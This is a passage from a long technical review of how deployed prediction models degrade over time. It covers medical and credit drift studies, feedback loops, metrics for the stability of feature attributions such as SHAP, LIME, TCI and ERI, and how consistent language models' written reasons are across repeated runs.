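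Performance degraded with age in 91% of the combinations. Some errors grew gradually, while others stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. In some cases the typical error stayed modest but the spread of errors widened. The type of model also mattered. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

The 91% figure is weak evidence about any particular kind of deployed system. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading it as the proportion of pathology tools that will degrade. Age alone is also a poor predictor of how much performance a model will lose. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-based GRU and LSTM for Loan Default Early Prediction* (2025), models trained on 2018 data did much worse at predicting 2022 defaults than models trained on 2019 data, but performance did not fall steadily as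 the gap between the training and prediction years grew.

A fixed model's average error depends only on the model and on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so a lasting rise in the error means that this distribution has changed. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. But they deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome, and their experiment does show that a model can fail badly when nothing in the data looks alarming.

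### Drift in deployed medical AI

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that estimates each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the original formula, fitted to 2016 data, to recalculate the scores of more than 5 million veterans a year. They mainly studied a cut-off that flags the top 10% of patients as high-risk.

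| Share of all patients | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then hospitalised or died | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| Flagged, but neither happened | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Not flagged, but hospitalised or died | 1.94% | 1.54% |
| Not flagged, and neither happened | 88.05% | 88.45% |

Accuracy, the sum of the first and last rows, was 89.87% in both years. But the share of flagged patients who were later hospitalised or died fell from about 18% to 14%, and the researchers estimate there were 18,288 more false alarms. No measure drifted significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The researchers link the later drift to the COVID-19 pandemic. But more than half of it had already appeared in the December 2019 scores, whose 90-day outcomes were measured in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning in the United States.

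Kolla and colleagues name two likely causes. Some inputs shifted, as patients had fewer office visits and more telehealth, and the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients. Judging by their figures, the second cause seems to matter far more. The score is a percentile rank, so it flags a tenth of patients however few are in danger. In both years, this tenth included about 48% of those who were later hospitalised or died. Even if that share had not changed at all, the rarer outcome alone would have reduced the proportion of correct flags to 14.4%. This would also explain why removing the shifted inputs from the model did not reduce the drift.

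*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment, with the models and thresholds unchanged. It tracked the AUC and the calibration slope. The AUC is the probability that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't. The slope is ideally 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

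| System | AUC before deployment, in the first six months, and later | Calibration slope in the same periods |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of hospital patients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from medical images | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

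In the first two systems, calibration worsened within six months while the AUC barely changed. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the decline late. Its model would still have ranked patients well, but too many or too few of them might have crossed the alarm threshold.

Calibration was worse in periods when more inputs were missing or late, for example because laboratory results were still pending. It was only weakly associated with changes in patients' demographics. These are correlations from four systems in one organisation, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline. But a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas the outcomes took between a day and eight weeks to arrive.

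### When a model changes its own data

Hospital staff used scores from the deterioration and sepsis systems to decide which patients needed attention. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, the prediction looks like a false alarm. High risk estimates then seem too high, which lowers the calibration slope. Some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured could therefore reflect successful treatment, which an observational study can't easily separate from real decay in the model.

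*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a victim of its own success and also describes the opposite, a self-fulfilling prophecy. In its hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO, a form of life support, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't receive ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted chance falls to 0%. Even if ECMO has improved enough to save such patients, the hospital can't learn this from its own data, because none of them receive it.

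Accuracy after deployment is therefore hard to interpret. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can harm patients while staying accurate, and that getting worse at ranking patients can be a sign that a model is helping them.

Retraining a model on data that its own use has altered can make it less accurate. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classifies, after one round of such retraining. Using one model can also distort the data for another. When a model for kidney injury was already in use, a new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Developers in Scotland faced this problem with a real system. According to *Development and assessment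 of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see and act on the previous version's scores while the new version was in development.

In lending, interest rates can create a feedback loop. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a model rates customers as risky, so they pay a higher rate, which makes them more likely to default. Rejections also distort the data because, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, later training data may include only approved loans. A lender that wrongly rejects all freelancers never finds out that many would have repaid. The AI Act also addresses feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after deployment.

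### Tests that catch the decay

The lender with too many freelancers or newly risky employees could try four tests:

| Test | More freelancers (data drift) | Riskier employees (concept drift) | Time to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun old cases | Misses it | Misses it | Immediate |
| PSI or KS on the inputs | Detects it | Misses it | Immediate |
| Feature attributions on new cases | Misses it | Misses it | Immediate |
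| Compare predictions with fresh outcomes | Detects it | Detects it | About a year |

**Feature attributions** on live data can show whether drift affects an input that matters to the model. If incomes fall and the model relies heavily on income, the attributions shift. But they don't reveal a rise in freelancers if the model ignores employment type. They also can't detect pure concept drift in a frozen model, since they depend only on the model and its inputs.

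Attributions can also stay almost constant while the default rate changes. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a credit model on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016. The default rate fell from 23.1% for loans from 2017 to 15.8% for those from 2018, yet the model ranked its inputs by importance almost identically in both years, with a correlation of 0.996. Part of the fall may be due to late outcomes, because the dataset excludes loans that were still running.

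**Fresh outcomes** are the only direct check on accuracy, but they take time to arrive, and the check needs enough cases. Detecting a rise in the default rate from 5% to 9% requires about 640 loans in each period, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. If people act on the predictions, the lender or hospital also needs a comparison group. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some hospitals or wards to use the model and others to work without it.

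A model's accuracy may fall after deployment because the model has aged or because the new cases are harder. To account for this, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares each old clinical model with a "newborn" one, trained on data from the same year as the test. After two years, a model trained on only one year's data was 11.5% worse than the newborn, while the paper's own method was 2.64% worse. *Drift Happens* (2026) extends the comparison to a grid, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period.

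A fall in a frozen model's score can overstate how much the model has aged. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), a frozen fraud detector's F1 score, which combines missed fraud and false alarms, fell from 0.27 in the first test period to 0.20 in the last, and more than half of the inputs had shifted. Detectors trained on later data also did worse in the last period, and the best of them reached only 0.22. Replacing the frozen detector with any of these would have recovered at most 0.02 of the 0.07 it had lost.

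## How is the stability of feature attributions measured?

Feature attributions, the numbers that show how much each input feature contributed to an output, can change when someone repeats the calculation, edits the input slightly, retrains the model or applies it to newer cases. Researchers measure each kind of change differently, because a difference that is normal after retraining would be a fault in a repeat of the same calculation.

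### How SHAP and LIME work

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the screening system gives an average application 64 points and a particular one 71. SHAP starts from the average and adds the applicant's actual features one at a time. A feature's effect can depend on when it joins, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

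| Order | Effect of experience | Effect of missing certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 64 to 78: +14 | 78 to 71: −7 |
| Certificate first | 61 to 71: +10 | 64 to 61: −3 |
| Average | +12 | −5 |

The two averages add up to 7 points, the difference between 64 and 71. Until SHAP adds a feature's actual value, it usually fills in values from other applications, called the background data.

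The number of possible feature orders grows quickly, from two for two features to more than 3.6 million for ten. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. Most SHAP software therefore takes shortcuts. Kernel SHAP works with any model but normally tries only a random selection of feature combinations, so its results can vary between runs. Tree SHAP uses the structure of models built from decision trees and needs no random selection.

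LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one input:

1. Create many variations of the input by removing or changing random parts of it.
2. Get the model's prediction for each variation.
3. Give more weight to the variations closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to these predictions, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The weights in the formula are the attribution.

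### Repeating one explanation

LIME draws new random variations in each run, so it fits a slightly different formula each time. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust" to this because it gives distant variations little weight. But in a later test reported in *S-LIME* (2021), LIME was run 100 times on a single prediction of a breast cancer model, selecting five features each time, and only three features appeared consistently. This is partly because the technique LIME uses to select features can let in irrelevant ones.

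*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two measures for such repeated runs, both from 0 to 1. The Variables Stability Index measures whether the runs select the same features. If three of five features always match and the other two never do, any two runs share 60% of their features. The Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature gets similar numbers in each run. A method can score high on the first index and low on the second, for instance if it always selects experience but gives it 5 points in one run and 14 in the next.

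More variations per run make LIME steadier, but *S-LIME* points out that users can't tell how many they need without repeated experiments. Fitting the formula to a wider neighbourhood can also help, though a simple formula then usually matches the model less well. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a search for the most stable setting that still matches the model acceptably well.

DFKI, a German AI research centre, notes in its online catalogue of explanation metrics that repeating an explanation is only necessary for methods that involve chance. This holds if the model always gives the same output for the same input. A language model on an endpoint may not, so even a method without randomness can give different attributions between runs. Suppose a tester removes the line about experience from a CV and takes the fall in the score as the line's attribution. If each score has a standard deviation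 of 4 points between runs, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. An attribution of 5 points, based on one run with the line and one without, could easily be noise.

### Small changes to the input

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, a study from Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models classify film reviews and news articles. They removed one word at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell. They called the word whose removal caused the largest fall the top word. They then made small changes to the text, such as typos or missing words, and checked whether the top word stayed the same. Six models, 200 texts from each of three datasets, and 18 kinds and degrees of change gave 64,800 cases.

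The flip rate, the share of cases in which the top word changed, was 0.470 for two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa. These are small, older models that read a whole text at once and are mostly used to classify it. For four decoder models, which generate text one token at a time, the average was 0.125. Their individual rates ranged from 0.150 for Llama 8B to 0.083 for Llama 70B.

| Change to the text | Flip rate, encoders | Flip rate, decoders |
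|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Using synonyms, or translating into German and back | 0.027 to 0.030 | 0.021 to 0.022 |
| All changes | 0.470 | 0.125 |

The encoders kept the same answer in over 99% of cases, so a test that checked only the answers would have rated them very robust. According to Zhang and colleagues, auditors objected to encoder explanations in personnel and finance work because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a warning.

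The study tests the effect of disturbances by comparing two versions of a text on one unchanged model, so its flip rates don't measure whether explanations stay the same over time. They also don't show that the decoder design itself causes the difference between decoders and encoders, because the smallest decoder has over 50 times as many parameters as either encoder.

The way the researchers define the top word may also exaggerate the gap. Their formula identifies the word by its position in the text. If their software does the same, deleting an earlier word counts as a flip even when the top word stays the same. Ties also matter, because the formula resolves them in favor of the leftmost word. When a model is so confident that removing any single word makes no measurable difference, all words tie and the first word is ranked top both times, so the model looks perfectly stable. The researchers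 found a similar gap when they counted only cases with an unchanged answer, but this check can't rule out either effect.

The flip rate also depends on the explanation method. On a small set of BERT's cases, it was 0.589 with the removal method and 0.744 with LIME. Some of LIME's extra flips may come from its own randomness, which one could measure by repeating LIME on the unchanged texts.

A flip rate uses only the top feature, but Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compare the whole ranking in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* They create about 100 variations of an input, keep those that get the same prediction, and average the rank correlation between the original attribution and each new one. They recommend variations that resemble real cases, because random noise can produce impossible ones, such as an applicant aged 20 with 15 years of experience. A model's behaviour on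 impossible applicants is weak evidence about its explanations for real ones. Their method therefore moves each case slightly towards a typical case from a similar group.

### Retraining with another random seed

When training a neural network, the software sets the starting weights at random, shuffles the training examples, and often switches off random parts of the network (dropout). Two developers who use the same data and settings but different random seeds therefore get different models, often with almost the same accuracy.

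The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

Equally accurate models can explain a prediction differently because features often carry the same information. Suppose an applicant's number of past projects always rises in step with years of experience. One model may use only experience and give it +12 points. Another may use only projects and give those +12, while a third gives 6 points to each. All three predict the same score for every applicant, so an accuracy test can't distinguish them. If the two features no longer rise together, for instance because people with long careers but few projects begin to apply, the models will predict different scores too.

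Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested which source of training randomness most affects feature attributions. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying the starting weights, the order of the examples, the dropout, or all three. They then compared the most important features in pairs of similarly accurate models that gave the same answer. On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally led to the least overlap in these features. On the two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference.

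The networks' predictions also varied. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy, but at least two networks in the Rashomon set disagreed on up to half of the images. An image counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so two randomly chosen networks would disagree much less often. Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who averages the attributions of several models also report how much those attributions differ.

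#### Mean Correlation With Mean Explanation

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, propose a single number for how much explanations depend on the seed. A tester trains many models that differ only in their seeds, keeps a group with no significant difference in accuracy, and selects texts on which all of them agree. The tester then correlates each model's attributions with the average attributions of the others:

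MCWME = (1/m) Σ corr(a_s, ā_−s)

Here m is the number of models, a_s is the list of word attributions from model s, and ā_−s is the average list from all the other models. An invented example with three models and three words gives 0.31:

| Model | "experience", "certificate", "the" | Average of the other two | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 1, 0 | 4, 5, 0 | 0.43 |
| B | 7, 2, 0 | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 0.72 |
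| C | 1, 8, 0 | 7.5, 1.5, 0 | −0.22 |

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 language models for each task and compared about 100 equally accurate ones. They used a deterministic attribution method, so all the variation came from training. In the simplest task, every ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the task was to classify sentences by name. The explanations were almost perfectly stable because nearly all the models highlighted the name.

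The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second group. The models still made no mistakes, but the metric fell to about 0.7 for that group. Their method can only score words that are in the text, so it can't highlight a missing name. A screening system that reads CVs as plain text has the same problem with a missing certificate. The attribution has to go to other words, and which ones may depend on the seed.

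Among the real tasks, explanations were more stable for sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for sorting French press articles into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, but the texts also differed in length and language.

A moderate score can hide complete disagreement between two groups of models. Suppose 50 of 100 models give all the weight in a ten-word sentence to "experience" and the other 50 give it all to "certificate". The average gives half the weight to each word, so every model correlates fairly well with it and the metric is about 0.66. Bogaert and colleagues note that such clusters are possible and recommend also looking at plots for individual words.

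They also found that explanations were more stable when they trained only the last part of a French language model. With that training, the seven most important words in one short text came from a pool of ten words across 100 seeds. When they trained the whole model, most of the text's 51 words made the top seven at least once.

### Passage of time

A fraud detector's attributions may differ after a year in use because the transactions have changed, the bank has retrained the model, or both. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, separated these causes using an artificial dataset of card payments. Wu trained one model on the first three months and then kept it fixed, and retrained another every month on all the data so far. For each of 21 months, Wu averaged the size of each feature's SHAP values and measured how far these averages had moved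 since the previous month using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when nothing has moved.

| Transactions | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Fraud only | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 |

The movement in attributions tripled with retraining across all transactions, but for fraud, the changing cases alone caused most of it. A bank that looks only at the average over all transactions could miss a large change in the explanations its fraud investigators read.

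Some of the difference between the rows is sampling noise. Wu used up to 2,000 transactions a month for the first row, but had only 258 to 592 frauds a month. With the fixed model, the figure for all transactions fell from 0.017 with a sample of 1,000 to 0.012 with 2,000 and 0.009 with 5,000, which is roughly how noise would shrink. If the pattern continues to smaller samples, a sample of 400 would give about 0.027. Explanations for fraud would then have moved about twice as much as those for all transactions, rather than almost five times as much.

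#### The Temporal Consistency Index

Comparing attributions from consecutive months gives a list of distances. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* (Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral, 2026) turns such a history into one score, the Temporal Consistency Index (TCI), which measures how predictable an attribution is from its own past.

Let F_t be the attribution in period t, such as the median SHAP value of one feature. The index first computes an expected value, F̂_t, from earlier periods:

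F̂_t = (1 − λ) F̂_t−1 + λ F_t−1 + β d_t−1

d_t = (1 − μ) d_t−1 + μ (F_t − F_t−1)

The starting values are F̂_1 = F_1 and d_1 = 0. A high λ gives more weight to the latest value. The term d_t tracks the recent trend, β controls how much the trend affects the expected value, and μ controls how quickly the trend adjusts. The parameters λ, β and μ all lie between 0 and 1.

The index then divides each surprise by s, the median distance of the values from their own median, and converts the result into a loss between 0 and 1:

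r_t = (F_t − F̂_t) / s

TCI = 1 − Σ ω_t × r_t² / (τ² + r_t²)

The sum runs from the second period to the last. The weights ω_t add up to 1 and are normally equal. The higher τ is, the larger a surprise must be to count. A TCI of 1 means the attribution was fully predictable.

Suppose the attribution for experience is 0.40, 0.42, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.61 in five consecutive weeks. With λ = 1 and β = 0, the expected value is simply last week's value. The median is 0.42, and the distances from it are 0.02, 0, 0.01, 0.18 and 0.19, so s is 0.02. With τ = 3, the losses are:

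| Week | Value | Expected | r | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.42 | −0.5 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 9.5 | 0.909 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.027 |

The average loss is 0.27, so the TCI is about 0.73. The jump in week 4 causes about 85% of the loss, so the tester knows to examine that week.

The score depends heavily on the settings. With τ = 1 the same series scores 0.53, and with τ = 10 it scores 0.88, so two TCIs are comparable only if the settings match. A single jump also has little effect on the score of a long series. Over 52 weeks, it can lower the index by at most 1/51, or about 0.02, and a tester who looks only at the total would miss it. The index can also give a perfect score to a series that isn't constant. The definition treats a series as constant if s is zero, but s is zero whenever more than half of the values are identical,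 so 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 would score 1 despite the jump.

Ostrowski and colleagues tested the index on simulated data with three features, in which calm periods alternated with sudden shifts, gradual shifts and noisy periods. They trained a tree-based model and a neural network on an initial stretch that included every kind of disturbance, then kept both models fixed for nine further windows. The AUC never fell below 0.93. The SHAP values for the stable class barely changed until the last few windows, while those for the unstable class changed considerably, following the recurring shifts in the data.

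An accuracy monitor would therefore have missed the changes in the attributions. The inputs had changed and the attributions changed with them, which doesn't mean anything was wrong with the models or the explanations. The researchers say the index locates such changes but doesn't explain their cause.

#### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a broader set of measures, the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). It rests on four axioms:

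- **Small input changes** should cause only small changes in the attribution.
- **Duplicate features** should not distort it. If a dataset lists height in both centimetres and inches, merging the two should leave the explanation consistent.
- **Small model updates** should cause only small changes.
- **Small shifts in the data** should cause only small changes in the average attribution.

Each score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the attributions before and after a change. For time, the measure is ERI-T, which uses the distances between consecutive periods:

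ERI-T = 1 / (1 + average distance from E(x_t) to E(x_t+1))

In the series above, the four steps average 0.0575, so ERI-T is 1/1.0575, or 0.95. Other versions of the series show how it differs from the TCI:

| Weekly attributions | TCI | ERI-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.42, 0.41, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| The same values in points out of 100: 40, 42, 41, 60, 61 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| A jump a tenth as large: 0.400, 0.402, 0.401, 0.420, 0.421 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
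| A steady rise: 0.40, 0.4525, 0.505, 0.5575, 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

ERI-T depends on the units, so it can't be compared between systems that express attributions on different scales. It also gives a sudden jump and a steady rise the same score. The TCI distinguishes them but ignores the size of the movement, so a tiny fluctuation in an almost constant attribution can score as badly as a major change. A tester who uses the TCI should also report the change in the original units.

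The published results for ERI-T are hard to trust. Sengupta and colleagues compared several attribution methods with a baseline of random numbers. Converted from their distances, the ERI-T scores are:

| Method | Brain recordings | Movement sensors | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.533 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.513 |
| Random numbers | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

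The random baseline ranks first in the temporal test on all three datasets, when it should rank last. It did very badly when the researchers changed the inputs or duplicated features, so the problem seems specific to the temporal test. The paper also reports a distance of −0.29 for SHAP after model updates, although it defines distances as never negative.

The researchers stress that a method has an ERI-T of 1 if it gives every input the same explanation, even though this tells users nothing. In one of their tests, a gradient-based method scored only 0.21, yet a simple model built on the features it ranked highest explained 87% of the variation in the outcome.

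#### The choice of similarity measure

Two standard measures can lead to different conclusions about the stability of the same attributions. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compares SHAP values for credit decisions across several years. Cosine similarity was between 0.991 and 0.998, which suggests almost no change, but Kendall's rank correlation was between 0.758 and 0.912, which suggests noticeable reordering.

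Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest attributions, while Kendall's rank correlation gives every pair of features equal weight. Suppose five features have attributions of 12, 5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one year and 12, 5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the next. The cosine similarity is 0.9998. Three of the ten pairs have swapped order, so Kendall's correlation is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. An applicant who receives only the two main reasons would get the same two in both years.

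### When should an attribution change?

An attribution should not change at all if the input, the model and the background data stay the same and the method involves no randomness. A change in the background data is easy to overlook, but it can alter the attribution on its own. Suppose a model adds 4 points for each year of experience, and the average applicant in the background data has three years. For an applicant with six years, SHAP gives experience 4 × (6 − 3), or +12 points. If the company updates the background data and the average rises to five years, the same applicant gets +4, because SHAP now compares the applicant with a more experienced group. Neither the application nor the model has changed. A tester who wants to detect changes in the model should therefore keep the background data fixed.

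When a fixed model scores new cases, its average attributions should change as the cases do. In the credit study, income and employment status became more influential during economic downturns. An explanation method that didn't show this would be stable but unfaithful. Sengupta and colleagues expect explanations to change abruptly when the situation does, and treat abrupt changes as a warning sign only when the situation is stable. Stable attributions don't prove that conditions are stable, either. In the credit model that Tiwari tested, the ranking of features barely changed between 2017 and 2018, although the PSI of one input, the share of available credit in use, reached 0.33.

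After a model is retrained, its old explanations describe it less accurately. Ozechi tested this with a fraud detector by replacing the five features that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and measuring how much the score changed. On retrained models, replacing the features chosen by the original model's explanations changed the score only 72% to 77% as much as replacing those chosen by new explanations. A bank that stores the reasons for a decision therefore also needs to record which version of the model they belong to.

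After a model is retrained, its explanations may change because it learned something from the new data, or only because it started from another random seed. To find out which, a developer can train several models with different seeds on the old data and several on the new, then compare their attributions on the same cases. If attributions correlate at 0.9 between models trained on the same year's data but at only 0.6 between models trained on different years' data, the new data have probably changed what the models rely on. If both correlations are about 0.6, a different seed alone could have changed the attributions just as much.

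## Do language models give stable reasons for their answers?

A feature attribution has a fixed list of features, so a tester can compare two attributions number by number. A language model's written explanation has no such list. The model can word the same reason in many ways, or change the reason while keeping most of the words.

The number of changed texts is a poor measure of how stable a model's reasons are. In an experiment in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), two Llama models each decided 50 cases three times. The wording of the reasons changed in 40 of the 100 model-case combinations, and in 38 of those the decision was the same in all three runs. Some of the 38 may involve a different reason and others only different phrasing, but comparing exact wording can't separate them. An early draft of the paper described another model family's reasons as about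 36 times as unstable as its decisions. The final version withdraws this ratio, which divided a share of model-case combinations by a share of single answers.

### Comparing reasons instead of words

Suppose a lender's model refuses the same loan application three times and gives these explanations:

1. We refused the loan because your debts are too high.
2. Existing repayments already take up most of what you earn.
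3. We refused the loan because your savings are too low.

The reason given is debt in the first two explanations and a lack of savings in the third. The table compares each pair by Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by all items), first for words and then for reasons.

| Explanations | Overlap in words | Overlap in reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

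Word overlap gets the first two rows backwards. To fill in the last column, someone has to extract the reasons and assign each to a category, so the result depends on the categories. Explanations 1 and 2 no longer match if the tester's list separates total debt from monthly repayments, while all three match if it has a single category for "finances". The tester should therefore finalize the list before looking at the results. The list should also record whether each reason counts for or against the applicant, because long experience may appear as a strength in one run and as overqualification in another.

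**Embedding similarity** needs no list, but it may rate all three explanations as similar because they share a subject. The normal level of similarity also depends on the question, so a score that is ordinary for one question could be a sign of trouble for another. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek the same 44 questions about a research paper eight times. The average similarity between runs was 0.66 overall and 0.75 for questions that only asked for a description of the data and sources.

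A large distance between embeddings doesn't prove that the model is behaving differently. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) gradually altered the wording of programming tasks. Many explanations moved far from the original, but in more than half of these cases the program still passed the original tests.

**Entailment checks** use a model to decide whether one text follows from another. They detect contradictions well but can reject valid paraphrases. High debts don't strictly imply that repayments take up most of someone's income, so a check could classify explanations 1 and 2 as different. The check also has to run in both directions. "Your debts are too high and your savings are too low" implies explanation 1, but explanation 1 doesn't imply the part about savings.

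**A language model as judge** can assess directly whether two explanations give the same main reason. It handles paraphrases well, but fluent text can mislead it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judged whether answers were correct. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the judges rejected it 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often. Testers who compare a judge's ratings of separate explanations therefore risk measuring how persuasive the texts are. Asking only whether two reasons match reduces this risk, and people can check a sample of the judge's decisions.

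An explanation may also fail to support the answer it comes with. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models decided whether programs met their requirements and explained why. On one set of tasks, 60 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations didn't clearly agree with its verdict. The number rose to 89 when the model was also asked for a repair. GPT-4o labelled the explanations, so the counts depend on its judgment. They are still a reason to check each explanation against its answer before comparing runs.

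### Stable decisions with unstable reasons

Security analysts who use a language model to sort network traffic rely on its explanations to decide which warnings to trust. Turner, Gulum and Kantardžić (2026), in *Assessing the Stability of LLM-Generated Explanations in Network Security via Repeated Sampling*, measured decisions and explanations together. They ran four open models 30 times on each of 360 network traffic records from UNSW-NB15, a public dataset, for a total of 43,200 runs.

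For the decisions, they measured how often the majority vote was correct and used entropy to measure how much the votes varied. For the explanations, they averaged the embeddings for each record to get a centroid and measured how far each explanation was from it. All 30 decisions on a record can agree even when the explanations are widely scattered.

The study found that models with good accuracy in a single run can still differ clearly in how stable their decisions and explanations are across runs. When explanations were unstable, it was often because isolated runs gave outliers on particular records while the other runs agreed.

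Outliers like these barely affect an average. Suppose 29 of 30 explanations have identical embeddings and one points at a right angle to them. The average cosine similarity to the centroid is still 0.97, although the outlier scores only 0.03. A tester should therefore report the lowest similarity as well as the average. Small tests will usually miss such cases. If a strange reason appears in one run out of 30, a five-run test has an 84% chance of missing it.

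The results so far come from comparing embeddings and exact wording. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) comes closer to comparing the evidence itself. Shergadwala, who works at Workday, had four models judge 320 performance reviews and career statements that AI had written from invented employee profiles. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about every text and justified its answers, in 90 runs at temperature zero.

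Software then extracted the main evidence (a number, a quotation or a short claim) from each justification. It converted the evidence into embeddings and grouped those that were almost identical. The stability score is the share of runs in the largest group.

| Question about the text | Share of runs in the largest group |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career vision action-oriented? | 35% |
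| Does the review avoid absolute terms? | 47% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
| Does the review contain at least two project examples? | 96% |
| Does the review contain the required phrase about areas for growth? | 99% |

The yes-or-no answers agreed in more than 99% of runs on average, for both factual questions and matters of taste. The evidence given for them was stable only when the text contained something definite to cite, such as a phrase or a named project.

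On average, the largest group of runs citing the same word count made up only 19% of runs. Since a text has only one correct count, at most about 19% of runs, on average, can have cited it. A judge that answers "yes, 185 words" in one run and "yes, 192 words" in the next may well have the right answer, but its evidence is unreliable. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for such checks and language models only for questions that code can't answer.

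The low scores for questions of taste are harder to interpret. Shergadwala made the grouping strict enough to separate "155" from "156" and used the same threshold for claims in prose. That threshold could easily put two paraphrases of the same reason in different groups, so some of the instability may be harmless rewording.

The score also depends on the number of runs. For the 200-word limit, it was 33% with five runs and 21% with 30. Part of this drop is built into the measure, because with five runs the largest group is always at least 20%.

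Reasons can also vary when wording plays a smaller part. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) had models choose between two invented profiles and report which attribute decided it. Exact agreement across repeated runs and reworded prompts was uncommon, but this result does not separate run-to-run variation from the effect of rewording.

### When the evidence changes

Like feature attributions, written explanations should change when the evidence does. If the loan applicant pays off all debts and the lender still refuses, the explanation should no longer mention debt. If only the format of a phone number changes, the explanation should stay the same.

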